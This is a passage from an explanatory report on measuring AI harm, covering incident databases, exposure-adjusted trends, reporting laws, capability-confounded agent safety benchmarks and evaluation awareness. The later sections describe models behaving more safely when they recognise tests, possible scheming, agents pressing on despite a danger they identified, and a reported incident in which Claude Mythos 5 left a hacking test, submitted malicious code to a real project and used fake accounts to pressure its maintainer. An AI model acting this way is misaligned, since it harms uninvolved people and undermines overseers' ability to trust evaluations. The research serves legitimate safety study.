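Both databases lean towards highly visible, English-language cases. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of what this leaves out: a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. Companies see far more incidents than journalists do but have reason to keep quiet because, as McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, a plaintiff's lawyer could use a frank written account of a failure against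 them. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to contribute, and concedes that after eight years they mostly haven't.

The kinds of incident in the databases have changed too. In MIT's tracker, the proportion of incidents caused by a system's lack of ability has fallen every year since 2021, while the proportion caused on purpose has risen. Journalists' interests also shift. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some took a growing share of coverage while others faded or came and went. A fall in reports on a theme may only mean that journalists have lost interest in it.

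### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues borrow from epidemiology, where researchers have long had to use incomplete records to estimate how fast a disease is spreading. Their method starts with a monitoring question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count, and over what period. "Are chatbots getting more dangerous?" is too vague, because two analysts could answer it with different harms and users in mind.

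The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two successive periods, using the best evidence available. The best evidence is direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources into an estimate. If that isn't possible either, experts suggest a plausible range, and the analyst abstains if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree. Incident databases usually give only a minimum for total harm. The analyst gives the result the same confidence level as the weaker of the two estimates.

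Comparing the two trends shows whether harm grew faster than exposure, and so whether harm per use rose or fell. That gives four possible trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

The recommended responses are urgent action for an escalating harm, close monitoring for a mitigating one, targeted protection for a concentrating one, and continuing as before for a receding one. The worked example at the start of the section would count as mitigating. That label can be too reassuring, because total harm still rises whenever use grows faster than harm per use falls.

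The method works even with biased data, as long as the bias stays the same, because a steady bias cancels out of a trend.

The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that the true value very probably lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer draws thousands of random values within those limits and works out the trajectory for each draw. The result is a set of probabilities, including one for "unclassifiable", which rises when the direction of either trend varies between draws.

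Mengesha and colleagues decline to draw a conclusion in three of the five cases they work through. One concerns AI-enabled data breaches at large financial firms. In reports compiled by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose by about 40 percent. Most entries did not give the size of the firm, and the organisations supplying the data change from year to year. Nobody knows how many attacks failed, either. Rates of deliberate harm are especially hard to calculate because there is no full record of attempts.

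### Chatbots and self-harm

The most detailed example concerns the yearly number of conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them.

Mengesha and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database. A language model found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, and estimated how many harmful conversations each entry described. The estimated total rose from 2 conversations in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the twelve entries account for nearly all of the increase. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms.

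Mengesha and colleagues call such entries composite narratives because they describe a pattern rather than a single event. OpenAI's statement was a clear case of a reporting shock. Similar conversations presumably took place in 2024, but nobody had published a figure for them, so a company's decision to be more open looked like a many-thousandfold rise in harm. The OECD's monitor had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its matching entries rose from 8 to 77, but only one case in 2024 and three in 2025 remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed the composites and duplicates. Their software is supposed to abstain when either year has fewer than three matches, so neither database can support a trend here.

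Mengesha and colleagues built their main estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had also published how often successive models gave undesirable answers in a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues read those figures as a rate of about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October. They then applied the 0.15 percent share and these rates to weekly users of all chatbots in the United States, which they estimated at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

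| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose by about two thirds while harm per conversation nearly halved. The simulation gives a 58.6 percent chance that the trajectory is mitigating, 31.6 percent that it is unclassifiable and 9.8 percent that it is escalating.

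I would not put much weight on the totals, and the direction depends on one company's figures.

 

The 0.15 percent figure dates from late 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues apply it to both years, so their exposure trend is just the growth in the number of users. The estimate would miss any increase in people's willingness to confide in chatbots. The share of bad answers comes from conversations that OpenAI labelled difficult, so it probably overstates how often chatbots answer badly in ordinary ones. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm from exposure, so an error in the number of users would cancel out of the ratio.

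More importantly, yearly totals hide the rise and fall in monthly harm. On the same inputs, harmful responses came to about 135,000 in January 2024, roughly 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 in December 2025. Monthly harm was then back near its starting level, even with seven times as many users. An official who read in early 2026 that total harm was rising would have had outdated information, because monthly harm had fallen since the previous summer. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a spike followed by a reversal as a steady change.

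### Crashes per mile

Self-driving cars are the usual example of a field with a known denominator. American regulators require companies to report sufficiently serious crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of them for property damage. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but miles driven rose from about 57 million to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.5. The simulation gives a 91 percent chance that the trajectory is mitigating.

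Even here, nobody publishes a complete total of miles. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from a trade association's annual estimates and social media posts by Waymo, the largest operator. For 2025 they had to guess Waymo's share of all miles, and used the average of 49 and 68 percent. The 2025 rate is about 4.4 crashes per million miles with the lower share and about 7.5 with the higher one, so the rate falls either way.

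The reporting rules also changed in June 2025, when the regulator stopped requiring reports of minor crashes that caused less than $1,000 of damage. This would have lowered the later count even if the cars had driven as before. A company that expands from city streets to motorways will also have fewer crashes per mile without any improvement in its software. Still, an analyst can check each of these points against public records, which is rarely possible for chatbots.

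### When more reports are a good sign

The best evidence on how the share of incidents reported varies comes from hospitals. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight units of two teaching hospitals. She expected the better-led units to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then interviewed staff and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the recorded rates. Staff in the open units were apparently reporting errors that staff elsewhere concealed. Eight units is a small sample, but reports were also a poor measure of danger in larger comparisons. In 2015 Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues found no link between English hospitals' reporting rates and their death rates, and hospitals that reported more faced fewer negligence claims.

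Incident reports can rise while danger falls, as they did in American aviation. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Reports rose from about 5,000 a year in the late 1970s to about 100,000 a year in the late 2010s. Flights roughly doubled over that time, and fatal airline accidents became far rarer. Much of the improvement came from better aircraft and warning systems, so the figures do not prove that reporting made flying safer.

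Aviation also suggests that reporting can reduce harm as well as raise the incident count. If a larger share of incidents is reported but nobody acts on the reports, the count rises and harm is unaffected. If engineers use the reports to fix faults, harm later falls even though the extra reporting raises the count. Officials who respond to a rising count by punishing the companies that report most would then discourage the reporting that was reducing harm.

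Comparing serious and minor incidents helps to distinguish better reporting from worse safety. People rarely overlook a death but often overlook a near miss, so better reporting mostly adds minor cases. If reports of minor incidents double while deaths per use stay the same, better reporting is the likelier explanation, but if both double, safety has probably got worse.

### A steady count and worse harm

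It is also a mistake to be reassured by a flat count, because harm can rise while the count stays the same. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in each of two years. In the first year, each incident harms one person. In the second year, one incident harms 10,000 people and the other 99 harm one person each. The number of people harmed rises from 100 to 10,099.

Real entries vary at least that much. In January 2026 Booth reported an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A database that counts events could record the whole episode as one incident, just as it would a single faked photograph.

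A survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey provides a milder example. The share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8 percent in both 2024 and 2025, but this figure did not reflect changes among the organisations that had incidents. Stanford HAI found that the share of these with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, while the share with one or two fell from 42 to 29 percent. The share calling their own response excellent also fell, from 28 to 18 percent. More incidents per organisation does not mean that each was worse, and firms may have been using more AI.

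Publishing separate counts by severity, along with the number of people affected, would solve much of this. The drawback is more random error, because severe events are few. If a country averages two severe incidents a year, chance alone will produce four or more in about one year in seven.

### Who has to report in December 2026

Compulsory reporting could raise the share reported and make it steadier, but the existing duties are narrow.

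| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must report | Requires figures on use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Applies on paper, largely dormant | Suppliers of high-risk systems | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A few frontier developers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | A few frontier developers | No |

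The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Enforcement of the Act began a year later, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to take effect in August 2026, and in April Santoro still expected them to. An amendment in July postponed most of these rules. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates as December 2027 for one group of systems and 2028 for others.

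Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* does not include Article 73, which requires reports of serious incidents, in the part of the law it lists as postponed. But that part contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably applies to few systems until those rules take effect.

SB 53 covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and the RAISE Act will cover similar incidents. Neither law would cover the self-harm conversations, and neither requires individual reports to be made public. Reports under the EU law go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and could lead to federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

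Even the most prominent cases are hard to classify under the EU law. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the July 2026 test in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened.

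None of these laws makes companies state how many conversations or decisions their systems handled. The EU does require developers to monitor their products after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it prescribes no method of analysis. The closest existing data comes from another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms and search engines to publish their number of users every six months. OpenAI does so for ChatGPT's search feature. User numbers are much better than nothing, but they measure exposure only roughly, since one person may ask a single question a month while another talks to a chatbot all evening.

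A new reporting duty also changes the incident count. If 200 harms occur each year and a law raises the share reported from 10 to 60 percent, reports jump from 20 to 120 even though the number of harms has not changed. Officials can allow for this by continuing the old count alongside the new one and comparing the two lists. Suppose the new register holds 120 cases, a news database holds 50, and 30 appear in both. The register includes 30 of the database's 50 cases, or 60 percent, which suggests that it includes about 60 percent of all cases and that the true total is about 200.

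Epidemiologists call this method capture–recapture. It assumes that appearing on one list does not make a case more likely to appear on the other. Scandals tend to appear on both lists, so the method usually underestimates the total number of cases and overestimates the share reported. For now, only the authorities could make the comparison, because the individual reports are not public.

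## Does a better safety score mean a safer model or a change in ability?

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Researchers test its safety by giving it tasks that contain a trap, such as a file of private data that it ought not to share, and counting how often it does something harmful. Like an incident count, the result mixes exposure with conduct, because an agent that gets stuck at the login page never comes near the private file:

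unsafe rate = chance of reaching a risky step × chance of acting unsafely there

| | Reaches a risky step | Acts unsafely there | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Model A with B's ability | 90% | 60% | 54% |

Model B has the worse unsafe rate, although it behaves better when it has the chance to do harm. A company that will give one of these models a fixed list of tasks, and cares only about the number of unsafe acts, should use the last column and choose A. If the company needs a fixed amount of work finished, and that work requires the risky steps, B will do less harm. A developer who wants to know whether safety training has worked should look only at conduct. So should anyone planning for the next version, because A does less harm partly because it is less able. If A became as able as B and its conduct stayed the same, its unsafe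 rate would rise to 54 percent.

An improvement in ability can therefore raise a model's unsafe rate even when the model acts more safely at the risky steps it reaches. B reaches risky steps 1.8 times as often as A, so its unsafe rate would be lower than A's only if it acted unsafely at fewer than a third of them. The rate can also fall because a model has become less able. An update that broke B's web browser and halved the number of risky steps it reached would cut its unsafe rate from 36 to 18 percent, even if B acted no more safely at those steps.

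### Tasks that fail before the risk appears

Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, measured both parts. They gave seven models 356 office and programming tasks with working tools and simulated colleagues, some of whom tried to manipulate the agent. According to another language model that judged the runs, between 35 and 49 percent of tasks failed before any risky step, usually because the agent could not navigate a website, log in or use a tool properly. Vijayvargiya and colleagues left those tasks out of their unsafe rates. Multiplying the two parts together puts them back:

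| | Reached a risky step | Acted unsafely there | Unsafe, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 53% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51% | 63% | 32% |
| o3-mini | 57% | 73% | 41% |

GPT-5 acted unsafely at a significantly smaller share of its risky steps than DeepSeek-R1, by about ten percentage points. When unsafe behavior is measured across all tasks, that advantage disappears and GPT-5 looks slightly worse, because it got further through them.

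The split is less certain than these figures make it look. Two experts labelled a sample of 100 runs by GPT-4o and found that 21 percent had failed before any risk arose, while the judging model put that share at 42 percent. The judge often mistook an error message for a failed task. The experts classed 72 percent of all the runs as unsafe, twice the judge's figure.

Leaving out failed tasks creates its own problem, because models fail different tasks. Suppose two models both act unsafely in 20 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones. The weaker model completes only easy tasks, so its measured rate is 20 percent. The stronger one completes equal numbers of both, so its measured rate is 40 percent, even though the two are equally likely to act unsafely on tasks of the same difficulty.

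In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied task difficulty. Their benchmark, OASIS, has 375 harmful tasks of three lengths, with the harmful purpose disguised to different degrees. Some agents, including DeepSeek-V3.1, appeared to refuse more of the longest tasks than of the shortest. Ma and colleagues call this a "Complexity Paradox". They say the agents planned so badly that they failed the tasks, and these failures looked like refusals.

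A second experiment complicates that explanation. Ma and colleagues supplied the right tool for each step, so the agents no longer had to plan. Refusals rose for all eight models, although they should have fallen if bad planning were their main cause. Qwen3-235B-Thinking went from 27 to 70 percent, and GPT-5 from 78 to 91 percent. Ma and colleagues infer that the effort of planning weakens an agent's attention to safety. Alternatively, a ready-made list of tools may make a harmful purpose easier to spot. Either way, difficulty can raise or lower a safety score, so assuming that weak agents always look too safe will not correct for it.

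### Giving every model the same opportunity

A cleaner test puts each agent at the risky step. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 700 such moments from real phone use. In one, a user has asked for a song, and the screen shows that a paid subscription is required. The safe action is to ask the user, and the unsafe one is to pay. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant does no harm but has not shown good judgment, so Tang and colleagues count that outcome separately.

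When the models took a relevant action, it was unsafe 33 percent of the time for AutoGLM and 14 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They look about equally safe across all cases, with unsafe rates of 9.5 and 10.4 percent, because AutoGLM took no relevant action in 72 percent of cases, against 28 percent for Gemini.

Tang and colleagues also removed the screenshots in 200 of the cases. The average unsafe rate fell from 13 to 4 percent, because agents that could not see the screen mostly did nothing useful. This is strong evidence, since only the agents' ability to act had changed. Across the eight agents, general skill with phones had a correlation of 0.91 with taking any relevant action but only 0.24 with choosing safely. With so few agents, though, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from moderately negative to strongly positive.

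Another approach is to check that the agent can do the task when the risk is absent. *OSGuard* (2026) adds risks to computer tasks that the agent has already completed in their ordinary form. The agent still reached its goal every time, but unsafely in 37.8 percent of runs. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless twin. In one risky task, for example, a failed check should stop the agent from merging code, and in the twin the check passes. A risky task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts.

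Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol each passed 97.2 percent of the twins when they ran in Codex, a program that supplies a model with tools and instructions. But Qwen3.8-Max caused harm in 24 percent of the eligible tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol in 64 percent, a gap too large for ability to explain. The surrounding program also affects how often a model causes harm. GLM-5.3 passed 96.2 percent of the twins both in Codex and in a simpler program, but caused harm in 77 percent of tasks in Codex and 28 percent in the simpler program. Feng and colleagues point out that Codex instructs the model to keep going until it has finished, and they found runs in which a model identified a danger and cited such instructions as its reason to proceed.

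These percentages count a task as harmful if any one of four attempts did harm, so they overstate the risk of a single attempt. The score also leaves out any task whose twin the agent fails, whether because it lacks the skill or because it refuses a harmless request. The weakest model passed only about half the twins in some programs, so its score rests on far fewer tasks than the others'. Agents may also recognise that they are being tested.

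### A robot charged for succeeding

A faulty test can count success as harm. VLA-Arena is a public leaderboard for models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. It reports how often each model completes its tasks and a safety cost, which rises by 10 units for each violation, such as touching an obstacle or knocking over an object. Readers take a lower cost to mean a safer robot. In *Rewarding Success as Risk*, Jiang (2026) audited the program that calculates this cost, comparing the released version with the one that replaced it in the project's code in July 2026.

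The released version checked whether an object had fallen by comparing its position with a stored starting position, which was often wrong. In tasks with moving obstacles, the program stored a random orientation for each object, then rearranged the scene without updating the record. It also misread the order of the numbers that describe a rotation, which made the check too sensitive. In tasks with stationary obstacles, the stored positions were about 7 centimetres too high, so objects seemed to have dropped. The program also penalised fallen objects only if the robot completed its task, not if it ran out of time.

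Jiang exposed the fault by using a robot that never moved. The released version still classed the teapots as fallen in 87 percent of trials, and it classed the objects in the stationary-obstacle tasks as fallen in all 1,950 trials. The replacement reported no falls in 5,720 trials. Jiang then used both versions to score identical recordings of two models, π0 and SmolVLA, on the easiest tasks with moving obstacles.

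| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89% | 36% |
| Average cost, released version | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Cost per completed task, released version | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Average cost, replacement | 1.1 | 15.3 |

SmolVLA looks safer under the released version of the scoring, but π0 looks much safer under the replacement. The robots' movements were the same, so the change in scoring must have reversed the order. Under the released version, π0 had a lower penalty per completed task than SmolVLA but completed two and a half times as many tasks. Without the penalty for falls, the two models' remaining penalties under that version were statistically indistinguishable.

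Jiang also tested the explanation on new runs. Before collecting them, Jiang predicted three models' charges for falls on harder teapot tasks, using only the charges against the motionless robot and the number of tasks each model completed. The actual charges were 2 to 7 percent above the predictions.

The replacement is not a proven measure of safety either. It counts every moment of contact with an obstacle as cost, and nearly all of SmolVLA's extra cost came from runs in which it failed. Some of that cost reflects real disturbance, since an obstacle had shifted by more than 2 centimetres or tilted by at least 30 degrees in 79 percent of the SmolVLA runs where only the replacement recorded a cost for contact. But the released version tied cost to success and the replacement ties it to failure, so Jiang does not accept either version's ordering of the models as a safety ranking.

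Many published scores probably contain the fault. In one group of tasks, the released version applied an always-true check once per success, so its "safety cost" was exactly ten times the success rate. Jiang found that pattern in 26 of the 30 leaderboard entries, which is consistent with the faulty version but does not prove that it produced them. The project had labelled the replacement a non-breaking bug fix, and the package that users download still contained the old code in November 2026. Testing every new version with a motionless robot would have caught the problem with little effort.

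### How far safety benchmarks measure ability

Researchers suspected that safety scores mostly reflect ability even before these tests of agents. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve ordinary ability tests into one ability score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the ranking by ability with the ranking on each safety benchmark, and the two matched closely for around half of the benchmarks. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, and 1 would be a perfect match between the rankings.

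| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |

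Scores on tests of what a model knows about good behavior mostly rose with ability, while scores on the tests in the last two rows, which measure the model's own tendencies, fell. A developer who judged safety by ETHICS scores could therefore report progress while the model became more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because benchmarks that looked similar often gave different results.

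A high correlation does not make a benchmark invalid. More capable models may really hold fewer misconceptions, and Ren and colleagues accept that such a property will improve with capability. They object to presenting that improvement as the result of safety work. They also note that more capable models know more that could help someone build a weapon, so a model can improve on many safety benchmarks and still become more dangerous overall.

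Later results confirm the claim only in part. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer, even after it excluded failed runs. That link was clearest among proprietary models, whose developers may also have done more safety training. By contrast, *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

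*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four agent-safety benchmarks using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

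A constant answer exposed a weakness in R-Judge, much as the motionless robot did in VLA-Arena. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7 percent of the time:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

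Giving the same answer for every record scores higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones fixes this, because the constant answer then scores only 0.5.

The three benchmarks that most models completed also ranked the same 18 models differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, at 0.89, but recognized only 4 percent of R-Judge's harmless records as harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so weak ability may have helped this small model. Weak ability cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo, which did slightly worse on a test of scientific knowledge, scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm. The benchmarks test different behavior, so some disagreement is natural, but it means a developer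 cannot substitute one for another when choosing a model.

Wang and colleagues also produced evidence against the idea that safety scores simply measure ability. If they did, then among models with similar knowledge, those better at practical tasks should also have had better safety scores. The practical tasks were in customer service, and success on them had a correlation of 0.60 with knowledge. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues detected no association between success on these tasks and any of the three safety scores. But with about 20 models, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. The adjusted results also don't show how far a safety score reflects knowledge itself. On R-Judge, that depended on the measure. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge,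 while accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16.

One safety score, AgentHarm, did predict other safety behavior. After the same adjustment, it had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some correlation was likely because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, but differences in knowledge do not explain it.

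## What happens to a score when the model recognises the test?

Ability is one thing that can move a safety score while a model's conduct stays the same. Evaluation awareness is another. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it takes as real and in 1 percent of those it takes as tests. If r is the share of test cases that it recognises, its score is:

measured rate = (1 − r) × 10% + r × 1%

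When r rises from 20 to 80 percent, the measured rate falls from 8.2 to 2.8 percent. The score improves by about two thirds, but the model still misbehaves in 10 percent of the cases it takes as real, which include nearly all of its users' requests.

Rising recognition can also hide conduct that is getting worse:

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaves when it takes the case as real | Measured rate |
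|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8.2% |
| 80% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 20% | 4.8% |
| 80% | 37% | 8.2% |

In the third row, the model misbehaves twice as often in real use as it did at the start, yet its score is better, which is a sign reversal. The score would not be worse than it was at the start until the model misbehaved in more than 37 percent of real cases.

Over the later stages of training Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the rate at which the model mentioned being in a test rose from about 20 to 80 percent on one set of artificial scenarios, which closely resembled some of its training material. Training on such material may improve both the model's conduct and its ability to recognise tests, and the score alone cannot show how much each contributed.

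Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act (their chain of thought), so evaluators can search it for remarks about tests and count only the cases without one. Those cases give the correct 10 percent only if the model mentions every test it recognises. Suppose it recognises 80 of every 100 tests and mentions only half of those. Of the 60 cases without a remark, it takes 20 as real and has silently recognised 40, so its measured rate across them is 4 percent.

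### Changing what the model thinks

A correlation between recognising a test and behaving well is weak evidence that recognition causes the good behaviour. The most artificial tests may also contain the most blatantly harmful requests, which a model would refuse anyway. To establish the cause, researchers have to change whether the model recognises the test while keeping the request the same.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, tested 17 models on 313 harmful requests, each wrapped in a role-play jailbreak. They first varied the clues to the test across eight conditions, from no clue to a plain statement that this was an evaluation. Models mostly behaved more safely in the conditions where they recognised the test more often. They then began each model's reasoning with a fixed passage stating that this was an evaluation. With no other clue present, the share of safe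 responses rose by an average of 33 percentage points, and for one model, QwQ-32B, it rose from 9 to 98 percent. In three other conditions, the average gain was between 28 and 31 points.

This is good evidence that thinking about a test can make a model answer more safely, but it probably overstates the usual effect. The jailbreak had already made several models comply with almost everything, which left a lot of room for improvement. A passage about evaluation may also prompt a model to think about rules and harm in general. Recognition did not always lead to better conduct, either. DeepSeek-R1 still gave unsafe answers in 94.4 percent of cases where its reasoning had leaned towards refusing.

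In the same study, models were 2.55 times as likely to recognise the evaluation when they could see records of recent test questions, and their safety scores were 28.2 percent higher. An evaluator who runs hundreds of similar tasks through one agent with a memory may therefore be teaching it to recognise the tests.

Anthropic has tried to suppress a model's recognition of tests directly, without writing anything into its reasoning. A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text, and some patterns in them differ between obvious tests and ordinary use. In experiments reported in 2025, Anthropic found such patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and suppressed them while the model worked through its alignment tests. Suppressing some of them increased misbehavior, as one would expect if recognition had been reducing it. Even so, the model behaved about as well as its predecessors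 or better, which suggests that recognition accounted for only part of its improvement.

This method's weakness is that nobody can be sure the pattern represents only recognition. If it also represents some of the model's general caution, suppressing it would cause misbehavior unrelated to tests. Reading the activations without altering them is less intrusive. When Anthropic did that in its audits of an early Mythos model, it found signs of recognition in 7.6 percent of turns, and in most of those the model's written reasoning didn't mention a test.

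### When awareness changes little

Other researchers got a very different result in 2026 from eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used four sets of 500 questions, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. They took reasoning that had not mentioned a test and inserted a sentence that did. Because any interruption can change an answer, they also inserted a sentence of general reflection at the same place in other copies for comparison. When inserted about a third of the way through the reasoning, the sentence about testing made almost no difference on any of the four sets.

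They also removed mentions of a test by cutting the reasoning just before the first one and letting the model continue until it produced a version without such a remark. The effects were again small. When models brought up testing unprompted in some runs but not others, their answers differed between the two groups of runs by at most 3.7 percentage points.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Fan and colleagues put their passage at the very start, and the open-weight models also changed their answers more when the sentence came first. On political questions it made them 11.3 points more likely to avoid taking a side. The researchers suggest that a model settles on an answer early and remarks on the test afterwards, in which case the remark cannot affect the answer. Their models also faced no jailbreaks and rarely gave unsafe answers, so there was little bad behavior for awareness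 to reduce. As in the worked example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1.5 percent of the cases it takes as real and 1 percent of those it takes as tests. Raising recognition from 20 to 80 percent then lowers the score only from 1.4 to 1.1 percent.

Removing or adding a remark about being tested does not show the effect of recognition that the model doesn't mention. After researchers cut out the remark, many of the models kept producing new ones, sometimes for 20 attempts in a row, as would be expected if they still recognised the test. The averages also hid differences between models, and most of the effect on safety came from Qwen3-32B.

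Researchers also disagree about why models change their behavior. A common fear is scheming, in which a model deliberately deceives people to avoid being caught or modified. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes that some models may instead be giving researchers what they seem to want. In its experiments, the researchers told models that they were in real use. A schemer should then have misbehaved, but the models often kept behaving well and still suspected a test. Training models to be more sycophantic also made them more sensitive to signs of a test.

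The training result is the stronger of these, because a schemer might not believe a prompt that says nobody is watching, so continued good behavior under such a prompt doesn't rule out scheming. The paper also reports that current methods of inspecting a model's internals cannot distinguish the two explanations. The score is distorted in the same way under either one, but the explanation matters for predicting behavior outside the test. A sycophantic model adapts to whoever it is talking to, while a schemer waits until it thinks misbehaving is safe.

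Sycophancy would also explain why a test can make a model look worse than it is. When researchers reworded test prompts to resemble ordinary requests, several leading models became more honest and less deceptive. A contrived scenario may prompt a model to act like a villain. The figure given as 1 percent in the worked example could therefore be equal to or higher than the one given as 10 percent, and an evaluator has to find out which way recognition shifts a particular model's score on a particular test.

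### The test that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the data came from a routine test of hacking ability that the institute ran with open internet access and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

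The exercise was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It referred to the people involved as "personas". UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

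If Mythos 5 attacked only because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, better information should have prevented the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run. In long tasks, a model periodically summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. They took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real, and had Mythos 5 continue from there. Another model generated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

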